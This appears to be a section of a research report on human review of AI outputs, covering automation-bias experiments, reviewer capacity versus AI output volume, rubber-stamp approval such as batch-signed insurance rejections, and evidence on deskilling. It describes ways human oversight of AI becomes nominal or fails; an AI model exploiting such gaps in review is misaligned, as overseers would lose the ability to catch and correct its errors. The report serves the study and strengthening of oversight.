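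### Can a better design raise detection?

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who judged first to resist wrong advice better, as some earlier experiments with similar techniques had suggested. But in the last block, participants who had judged first overrode only 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that judging first does harm, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it helps.

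Judging first may have failed in the heart-sound experiment because participants could easily change their answers. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate, and their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. A reviewer in the benefits office who judges first could likewise abandon her view as soon as she reads a confident draft. The office could instead send every case where her first judgement differs from the draft to a colleague, so that her judgement counts even if she changes her mind. This would take time, since many of those drafts would be correct, and the experiment did not test it.

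#### Explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, which give the reviewer something to check, nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review in *AI & Society*, which covered 35 studies of automation bias, found that explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals.

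In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the averages are too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that a typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

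When participants received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was +0.30, though its margin of error includes zero. Feedback could plausibly help by showing people which explanations accompany wrong answers. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test its effect directly.

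Practice without useful feedback is probably not enough to teach reviewers to catch AI errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment by its writers in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The benefits office could give its reviewers feedback on wrong sums and on decisions that applicants later overturn on appeal, but not on every judgement about whether someone had a good reason to leave a job, because some of those have no agreed answer.

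In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) cites a Stanford analysis that concluded that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Using a page number next to each claim would probably be easier than doing the task unaided, but reading three paragraphs of reasoning might not be.

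#### Confidence signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

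This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The trial combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case signal, so we can't tell which helped.

The traffic light may help less in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. A language model's natural mistakes may be harder for other models to notice, because models' errors overlap, as Kohli's experiment with nine models showed. If the rating models share a mistake, the traffic light could turn green next to a wrong answer and make the physician more confident in it.

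#### Paying people to think

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfectly rational person may accept advice that is worse than her own judgement. Suppose a clerk gains €1 for a right decision and loses €1 for a wrong one, and that working out a case herself costs her effort worth €0.20. If she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 82%, working out the case raises her expected payment by only €0.16. She is therefore better off accepting the AI's answer, even though she knows her own is more likely to be right.

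They tested whether a bonus could change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with the help of an AI system, for at most £1.80. One group received 6 pence for every correct answer. A second received 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had not taken the AI's advice. The third also received 3 pence per correct answer, but their bonus for answering correctly without the AI's advice was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

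The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the combined human-AI result. The flat bonus encouraged people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy, because it rewarded independent work even where the AI was likely to do better. An employer who paid reviewers simply for disagreeing with the AI could have a similar problem. However, the targeted bonus does not direct extra effort to errors the AI makes with high confidence, and it can be paid only if someone knows the right answers.

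#### Training

The Pakistani physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after their 20-hour course. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians may benefit more from language models when they also receive such training. They could benefit by making better use of good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice.

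The targeted bonus and the traffic light both showed people which cases deserved attention, whereas judging first applied to every case. This may be why the first two worked better, but the experiments differ in so many ways that only a direct comparison could confirm it.

### Evidence from ordinary work

Detection rates from workplaces are much scarcer, because an office that knew about every error its reviewers missed would have corrected them. Researchers usually have to rely on indirect signs or wait for an accident to reveal which outputs were wrong.

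In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused an algorithm to show some wrong risk scores to the staff who decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The staff had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The Parliament Magazine also mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm and drivers who intervened when their self-driving car was getting into danger.

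These cases show that reviewers with independent knowledge can correct AI errors under real conditions. But the Allegheny algorithm produced a score, which a person can check against the rest of a file more quickly than they could check a generated report.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor who thought carefully about most patients and accepted one wrong assessment a week would hardly change the overall pattern.

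*AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checking draft reports on heart ultrasound scans could not tell the AI's drafts from human ones. The AI's reports were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard and might cut reading time substantially. These results do not measure how many wrong drafts the cardiologists would catch.

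### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reversed the usual arrangement by having AI check clinicians' work. The clinician examines the patient and records a diagnosis and treatment, and a language model called AI Consult reviews the record in the background. A green signal means it has found no problem, yellow suggests a second look, and red marks a serious concern that the clinician has to read. The clinician still makes the decision.

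*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits in 15 clinics to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who later said they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

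Like the participants who judged first in the heart-sound experiment, these clinicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's. But the AI interrupted them only when it found a possible problem, and they could question the patient again. If the AI missed an error, the patient was usually no worse off than without the AI. A false warning could still persuade a clinician to change a correct treatment, and the overall fall in errors does not show how often that happened.

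The benefits office could copy this arrangement by having its staff write the decisions and an AI system check them for mistakes. It would lose the time that AI drafting saves, but that might be worth it for refusals that could leave a family without any income.

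## What happens when AI produces more than people can review?

The benefits office receives 180 drafts a day, and its six reviewers have just enough time to check each one carefully. If the AI system produced more drafts, the reviewers would still have the same number of hours to check them. Naito bases the case against human review on this imbalance.

### Naito's argument

Naito starts with three claims. Legal liability for what an AI system produces stays with people, or with companies that people control, because no major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Biology limits how much a person can scrutinise in a day, and training and better tools don't raise that limit much. Competition and falling costs keep increasing AI output until it far exceeds that limit.

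If all of this is true, people will go on approving outputs they no longer have time to examine. Review then becomes nominal, and reviewers end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Naito expects this to get worse, because reviewers adapt to AI output and because serious penalties arrive only after a large failure. Since nobody can change who is liable or how human attention works, Naito concludes that only a limit on output can keep the expected loss within bounds:

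permitted output = min(AI output, human reviewing capacity)

If people can properly review 180 outputs a day, the AI system may deliver no more than 180.

Naito limits the argument to high-loss decisions that no program can check, and excludes fields where later statistics can provide an external standard. The argument is conditional on the three claims, and Naito does not estimate how fast output grows or how much people can review.

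The claim about liability is correct, but liability alone does not require anyone to check every output. A company can let some errors through and pay compensation, as Naito expects some to do. Each person's attention is limited, but an organisation can hire more people.

As evidence of growing output, Naito counted papers on Preprints.org. Between 2022 and 2025, papers in statistics and the theory of computation increased about fourfold, while papers in six fields that depend on fieldwork or laboratories, such as geology and ecology, increased about threefold. This difference fits the idea that AI speeds up desk work most, but the data come from a single website that was itself growing quickly. Naito also reports that filings at the Japan Patent Office rose to about 82,000 in December 2025, 2.7 times the previous month's number, and attributes the rise to AI drafting tools. One month of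 data can't show whether the rise will last, and neither example shows that output grows without limit.

### Four times as many drafts

Suppose the benefits office starts using AI drafts for three more benefits. It now receives 720 drafts a day but still has six reviewers. At the invented error rate of 2%, an average of 14.4 drafts a day are wrong.

If the reviewers look at every draft, they have three minutes for each instead of 12. If their detection rate falls from 80% to 40% as a result, they let 8.64 errors a day pass, 12 times as many as when the office had 180 drafts, but they also stop 5.76, twice as many as before.

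The reviewers could instead check a random quarter of the drafts carefully. They would then stop only 2.88 errors and let 11.52 pass. The quick checks do better in this example because they take a quarter of the time and still find half as many errors per draft. When there are more drafts than the reviewers can check carefully, and they choose at random which ones to examine, the result depends on the detection rate per minute:

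errors stopped per day = C · e · d ÷ w

C is the reviewing capacity and w is the time per check, both in minutes. If the three-minute checks caught fewer than 20% of errors, it would be better to check a random quarter of the outputs carefully.

| Invented response to 720 drafts a day | Wrong decisions that pass per day |
|---|---|
| No review | 14.4 |
| Careful checks of a random quarter | 11.52 |
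| Three-minute checks of every draft | 8.64 |
| Careful checks of the riskiest quarter, which contains 70% of the errors | 6.34 |
| Careful checks of every draft by 24 reviewers | 2.88 |
| A limit of 180 AI drafts, all carefully checked | 0.72, plus any errors in the other 540 cases |

The table leaves out false alarms, which can change the ranking. If quick checks of every draft reject 10% of the sound ones, they raise about 71 false alarms a day. At the earlier figure of €100 each, these cost €7,056, more than the €5,760 of harm that the checks prevent. Quick checks of everything are worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 8%. Careful checks of a random quarter of the drafts prevent less harm, €2,880 a day, but their false alarms cost only €1,764.

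### Code review under pressure

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

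Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, so these figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

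Whether the code got worse is less clear. The company accepted roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study therefore supports Naito's prediction about review better than the prediction about harm. Programmers can also test much of their code automatically, so software falls partly outside the scope of Naito's argument. And the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made it unusually easy for output to grow.

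The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in public AI projects from 224 organisations. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

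The software company mostly responded to its shortage of reviewers by having AI review the code. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, because the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it. Another software company, StrongDM, has gone further and instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

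### How much work each case takes

Naito's original formula compares a number of outputs with an amount of human capacity, which makes sense only if every output takes the same effort to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a second preprint by Naito that has not been peer reviewed, corrects this by adding the work per item, L:

V · L ≤ C

Ten complicated outputs can take more work to review than a thousand simple ones. A patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes an examiner far longer to review than one with three claims and ten pages, though each counts as one application.

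Naito divides the reviewer's work on each item into triage, judgement and response. Triage means deciding what kind of statement an output is, such as a fact, an inference or an opinion, and therefore which standard applies. Judgement means deciding whether the output meets that standard. Response is whatever the reviewer must do next, such as writing a rejection or explaining a treatment.

The 12 minutes per draft in the benefits office cover only triage and judgement. The reviewers reject 11.4% of drafts, although most of the rejected drafts are sound. If they have to write a new decision for each rejected draft, which takes 40 minutes, the average work per draft rises to about 16.6 minutes and the office can handle only about 130 drafts a day. A manager who plans for 180 a day will overload the reviewers even if every check takes exactly 12 minutes.

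Naito says that general-purpose AI makes triage unavoidable because its text, unlike a thermometer reading, has no fixed meaning. This is a bigger problem for someone reading a free-form report than for the benefits office, where every draft is a decision letter with a known layout.

In programming, the work of reviewing each item may be growing. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, author and month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may take different forms in different places.

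### Who can submit?

*Flow-by-Flow* also narrows the argument. A hospital has a fixed number of doctors and patients, so the amount of AI output to review levels off once every doctor uses AI. Naito now says that strengthening human supervision may be enough in such closed groups. But output can keep growing where anyone can submit material, such as patent applications, research papers and lawsuits.

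The newer preprint places AI support for doctors and judges among the cases where a limit on output is less necessary. This is a major concession, because medical judgements and court decisions were central examples in the original preprint. A court can belong both to this group and to the cases where a limit is more necessary, because it has a fixed number of judges but anyone can file a complaint.

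The benefits office is closer to a closed group. AI may encourage more people to apply or to appeal a refusal, but each person normally has only one claim to a given benefit. The number of drafts jumped to 720 because the office decided to use AI for more benefits, and it could have hired reviewers first.

### Hiring more reviewers

To check all 720 drafts carefully, the office would need 24 reviewers. They would let 2.88 wrong decisions through each day, four times as many as the original six reviewers did with 180 drafts. Hiring 18 more people is expensive, but writing 720 decisions by hand would take 80 people.

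Naito replies that extra reviewers increase capacity at best in proportion to their number, while AI output can grow much faster. *Flow-by-Flow* concedes that hiring helps but predicts that each further investment will help less. This reply is strong for a patent office, which anyone can flood with applications, but much weaker where the number of cases depends on how many people are ill or unemployed.

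Catalini and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis, but they recommend expanding verification through better monitoring tools, training and liability rules rather than capping output. In their economic model, people's limited capacity to verify AI work holds back growth, and companies have an incentive to use unverified output because others bear part of the risk. They also warn that automating junior jobs removes the work through which people become experts, which would make good reviewers harder to hire. Their model doesn't show how quickly verification could expand.

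### Rejecting claims in bulk

Review time can also be short because a company chooses not to pay for it. In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

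The system, called PXDX, compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each illness. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Cigna said it was "incorrect" to describe PXDX as a way to reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans sued the company over these reviews, and Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

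PXDX shows how little time a formally approved decision can involve, although it was not generative AI and Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Four minutes was Cigna's listed time for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that even this was too short to do the job well.

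The former executive whose team created PXDX said that reviewing each rejection individually would have required many more doctors. So Cigna's budget, rather than a biological limit, seems to have determined how long each review took. The company also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would rarely find out about a wrong rejection. One patient did appeal, and seven months after his $350 blood test, an independent doctor ruled that the test had been necessary.

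Naito proposes to ban batch approval and to require a minimum interval between approvals. Both rules would have prevented anyone from signing off 50 rejections in ten seconds. But neither would have ensured that a doctor opened the file, because a doctor can just wait four minutes for the button to become active.

### Ranking drafts by risk

An office that can't check every draft carefully may be able to predict where the errors are. In the invented example, carefully checking the riskiest quarter of drafts lets 6.34 errors through, fewer than quickly checking all of them. This advantage depends on how well the drafts are ranked by risk, and it disappears if the top quarter contains only half of the errors. If the top quarter contains just 25% of the errors, the ranking is no better than chance.

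Naito objects to methods that rely on judging whether AI output is correct, because an AI system can judge wrongly and a person runs out of time. But a ranking of drafts for review can use simple facts instead, such as whether the applicant had several employers or a payslip is missing. The ranking can be wrong about some drafts and still direct reviewers' time better than chance. The office could also rank by harm, putting refusals that would leave a family without income at the top.

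*Illusion of Control*, a 2025 paper on generative AI in finance, recommends a similar division of labour. Because people can't intervene quickly enough in high-speed trading, the paper proposes automatic limits and self-monitoring AI systems that refer only ambiguous cases to a person. This may suit trading, where a program can stop when losses reach a set amount. It would be less reliable in the benefits office, where a draft can look straightforward because the AI left out the fact that makes the case difficult.

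In the example, the drafts that nobody checks still contain 4.32 errors a day. If the AI system starts making a new kind of mistake in cases that look simple, the ranking will direct reviewers to other drafts. The office could use 18 of its 180 careful checks on a random sample of the low-risk drafts. However, this sample would contain only about one wrong draft every seven working days, so it could take months to notice a gradual change.

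### What a rate cap costs

A rate cap is a fixed limit on how many AI outputs may enter review per day. With a cap of 180, the office's reviewers can work carefully again and only 0.72 errors pass, but 540 people a day still need a decision.

If the office sends out the other 540 AI drafts without review, 10.8 more errors will pass, for a total of 11.52. This is the same as carefully checking a random quarter of the drafts, so the cap will have achieved nothing. If staff write the 540 decisions by hand, the office will need 60 more people, who will also make mistakes. If the applicants wait, the queue will reach 135,000 cases after a year of 250 working days.

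Whether a cap is worth its cost depends mostly on the harm per error. The cap prevents at most 7.92 more errors a day than quick checks of everything would. At €1,000 per error, preventing them is worth about €15 for each of the 540 cases the office must handle in another way, which would hardly pay for 40 minutes of someone's work. At €100,000 per error, it is worth almost €1,500 per case, and the cap would be easy to justify. This supports Naito's decision to restrict the argument to areas with high losses.

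Naito answers the complaint that people have a right to a decision by arguing that a right to apply isn't a right to immediate processing. Hospitals accept every patient but treat the most urgent first. An inventor can probably wait longer for a patent without serious harm, but someone with no income cannot wait indefinitely for a benefit. If the queue never stops growing, many applicants will in practice get nothing.

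*Flow-by-Flow* describes a way to cap submissions in places where anyone can submit, without judging their content. A patent office would count an application's pages, claims and citations, divide each number by what is typical in the field, and multiply the results. An application with twice the typical number of each would score eight. If the score was above a threshold, the applicant would have to wait in person at an office before submitting. If the basic wait was two hours, a score of eight times the threshold would mean waiting 16 hours. Filing one complicated application would be a nuisance, but filing 1,000 would take an enormous amount of human time.

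Naito acknowledges that such a rule would be hard on disabled people and those in remote areas, might conflict with laws that guarantee intake, and could drive applicants to other countries. It would also be unfair in a benefits office, where people with serious illnesses and irregular work tend to have the longest files. Naito offers the waiting room only as an example and would accept any mechanism that places a burden on an identified person for each application.

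The evidence for this design comes from a simulation in which a cap based on several such counts outlasted stronger supervision alone in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. The simulation's assumptions explain much of this result, because the reviewing load compounded at between 21% and 78% a year while capacity grew by a fixed amount each year. Under those conditions, hiring is almost certain to fall behind eventually. Naito also says the figures for how well the cap would work have no empirical basis, because nobody has tried it.

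### Setting the cap

Naito's original formula sets the limit at people's maximum capacity, although Naito says in the preprint that their effective capacity can be lower. If two of the office's six reviewers are on leave, the office can carefully check 120 drafts, not 180. If the cases are also harder than usual and take 15 minutes each, it can check 96. If the cap stayed at 180, the four remaining reviewers would have eight minutes per draft, and they would be rushing their checks again even though the office was officially within its limit.

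*Flow-by-Flow* recommends a more cautious method, in which an institution uses its own records to find the volume at which error rates begin to rise, then sets the cap somewhat below it. This is sensible, but the records contain only the errors someone noticed. When hurried reviewers miss more errors, the recorded error rate may stay flat or even fall, and a manager could conclude there is room for more drafts. The institution would have to place known errors among the real drafts to find the volume at which reviewers begin to miss them.

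## Do reviewers get worse at checking as they use AI?

The benefits office's reviewers may catch fewer errors next year than they do now, even if the office keeps to 180 drafts a day and allows 12 minutes for each, because working with AI output could itself make them worse at checking it. Degradation means this fall in the detection rate. Recovery means that the rate returns to its earlier level after rest, practice without AI or a change of task.

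The evidence on whether reviewers get worse at checking as they use AI is mixed, partly because at least four processes could be involved. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers normally do get worse, because long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

### Four processes

| Process | Cause | Likely time scale | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Long stretches of checking | Minutes to hours | A break or a night's sleep |
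| Growing trust | A long run of correct outputs | Days to months | Seeing the system fail |
| Loss of unpractised skill | The AI does work that reviewers used to do | Months to years | Practice, perhaps a lot of it |
| Adaptation to AI output | Repeated reading of AI-typical text | Unknown | Unknown |

The time scales are rough, and adaptation to AI output is only a hypothesis. The processes can also occur together. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to them. Some may be tired, but a wide-awake reviewer may also click "approve" because the last 50 requests were harmless.

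The false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that reviewers reject, can help show whether reviewers have come to trust the AI more or have lost skill. Suppose the detection rate in the benefits office falls from 80% to 60%. If the reviewers trust the AI more, they will need stronger evidence before they object, and in the simple signal detection model their false-alarm rate would drop from 10% to about 3%. If they have lost skill instead, the false-alarm rate might stay at 10% while their sensitivity falls from about 2.1 to 1.5.

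In the heart-sound experiment, some participants gave up correct answers even though their unaided accuracy held steady. This points to trust in the AI rather than a loss of skill, at least within one session. Evidence on trust over longer periods is harder to interpret. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites figures showing that developers accepted 30% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at first and 34% six months later. The developers may have come to trust Copilot more, or learned when to ask it for help.

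### Adaptation to AI output

Naito proposes the following mechanism. AI text is more regular than human writing, and a reviewer who reads a lot of it learns its patterns and gradually comes to treat them as normal. Text that fits the patterns then surprises her less and feels easier to read. A sense that something is off often prompts a closer look, so she becomes more likely to miss a wrong fact or a gap in the reasoning when the format and vocabulary are what she expects. This could happen even when she is rested and paying full attention.

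A reviewer in the benefits office reads about 7,500 draft letters a year. If every letter states the applicant's income, then the rule, then the conclusion, she may not notice when a letter with the same order and tone uses last year's income limit.

Naito infers this mechanism from general theories of perception. One is predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and learns when those predictions are wrong. Naito also uses research on processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to process. Naito says the preprint is not a completed longitudinal study, which would follow the same reviewers over time.

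The theories are also consistent with reviewers getting better at checking as they use AI. Someone who knows a pattern well may notice departures from it sooner. Naito partly agrees, suggesting that reviewers may get better at telling apart the options in front of them while missing risks that appear in none of them. For example, a reviewer might become good at choosing the better of two AI-written refusals without noticing that both left out the applicant's illness.

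Naito also cites findings that people who write with language models use less varied words and sentence structures, and concludes that reviewers lose some of the vocabulary they need to recognise errors. But these findings are about what people write, not which errors they notice. Naito also describes the model by Park and colleagues as independent support for the mechanism, but that model represents skill lost through lack of practice and has no term for the effect of reading AI text.

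According to Naito, rising output makes reviewers worse at checking because it increases their exposure to AI. But exposure increases only if each reviewer reads more. A reviewer who checks 30 drafts a day has the same exposure whether the office produces 180 drafts or 720.

If reviewers do adapt this way, the office's own records could hide it, as they could with hurried reviews. When the hypothetical detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of errors that pass doubles to 1.44 a day, but the number that reviewers catch falls from 2.88 to 2.16.

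An experiment could refute the hypothesis for a particular kind of work. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to check either AI-written or human-written drafts for three months. Both groups would have the same workload, the same rate of errors in their drafts and the same amount of independent casework, and neither would know whether AI or people wrote the drafts. Both would then look for known errors in fluent, AI-typical text. Naito's mechanism implies that the group that checked AI-written drafts would have become less sensitive to those errors. If that group did at least as well as the other, and the study was large enough to rule out a meaningful decline, the hypothesis would be wrong for that work.

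### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals' skills decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Some clinics use AI to point out possible growths during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

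The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

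Zhou's main objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. After AI was introduced, the exam date determined whether a patient's examination used it, but it is unclear whether this was true of everyone in the second group. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Hurried inspections could have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or other trends could have affected a comparison of two three-month periods.

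Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference between the groups should have raised the detection rate and does not explain its fall.

Lack of practice does not obviously explain the decline either, because the doctors still performed an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after it was introduced. If the decline was real, they may have changed how they look at the screen rather than lost a skill they had built up over decades. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes moved a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when an AI system was marking growths. But that study measured eye movements during AI use, so it does not show that the habit persists without AI.

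#### The Norwegian follow-up

A longer study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

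| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the inexperienced doctors, the adjusted odds were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), so their higher raw figure of 36.3% is not good evidence of lasting improvement.

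The study could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty interval allows a final rate of about 23% to 31%. Individual doctors also varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Ordinary learning over about two years could also have hidden some loss of skill, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

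Other evidence suggests that AI need not damage unaided work. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But the study evaluated only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have affected the result.

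Together, these studies make a large and inevitable loss of skill unlikely but leave a smaller one possible. They also tested a different task from review in the benefits office, where a reviewer has to find mistakes in text that the AI has already written. The doctors searched for growths themselves while the AI added marks to the picture, and the researchers then tested how well the doctors searched without it.

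### Unaided performance after generative AI

Studies of generative AI have mostly tested learners. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Some students could use GPT-4 freely during four 90-minute sessions, and in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Another group used a version that gave hints but no direct answers, and their exam scores did not fall.

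*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) cites similar results from writing and programming. People often did better work with AI, but remembered less or performed worse once they had to work without it. The effects differed between users.

These results support the explanation that people learn less when AI does the part of the task they would have learned from. This is a serious concern for trainee caseworkers, who may never learn to decide a benefits claim if they only approve drafts. The results are weaker evidence about a reviewer with ten years' experience, because failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one.

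In another widely cited experiment, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less of the brain activity associated with engagement than people who wrote without AI. This would be expected if ChatGPT did much of the work on the essays, and it does not show that the participants could no longer write or check an essay themselves.

The students who received only hints show that AI use need not reduce what people learn. Feedback may also help reviewers learn, although Berger and colleagues' reanalysis provides only indirect evidence. Both results suggest that how people use AI matters at least as much as how long they use it.

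### A model with a sudden collapse

Since few studies follow people for years, some researchers have used equations to explore what might happen. Park and colleagues model how skill and delegation affect each other. Let S be a person's skill, D the share of tasks they delegate and A the capability of the AI, all between 0 and 1. Skill changes according to this equation:

rate of change of S = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

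The part before the minus sign is learning, which depends on the learning rate (α), existing skill, how much is left to learn (1 − S) and the share of tasks the person still does (1 − D). The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again very slowly. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

Suppose a person has a skill of 0.8, and α and β are both 0.05. Per time step, her skill rises by about 0.003 if she delegates a tenth of her tasks, but falls by about 0.016 if she delegates half.

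Delegation changes too:

rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[γ(A − S) + δD̄]

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (A − S) and when average delegation (D̄) is high. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. Delegation lowers skill, and lower skill makes delegation more attractive, which creates a feedback loop.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. Skill fell most steeply at a capability of about 0.85, which is their threshold. This threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the simulation's constants.

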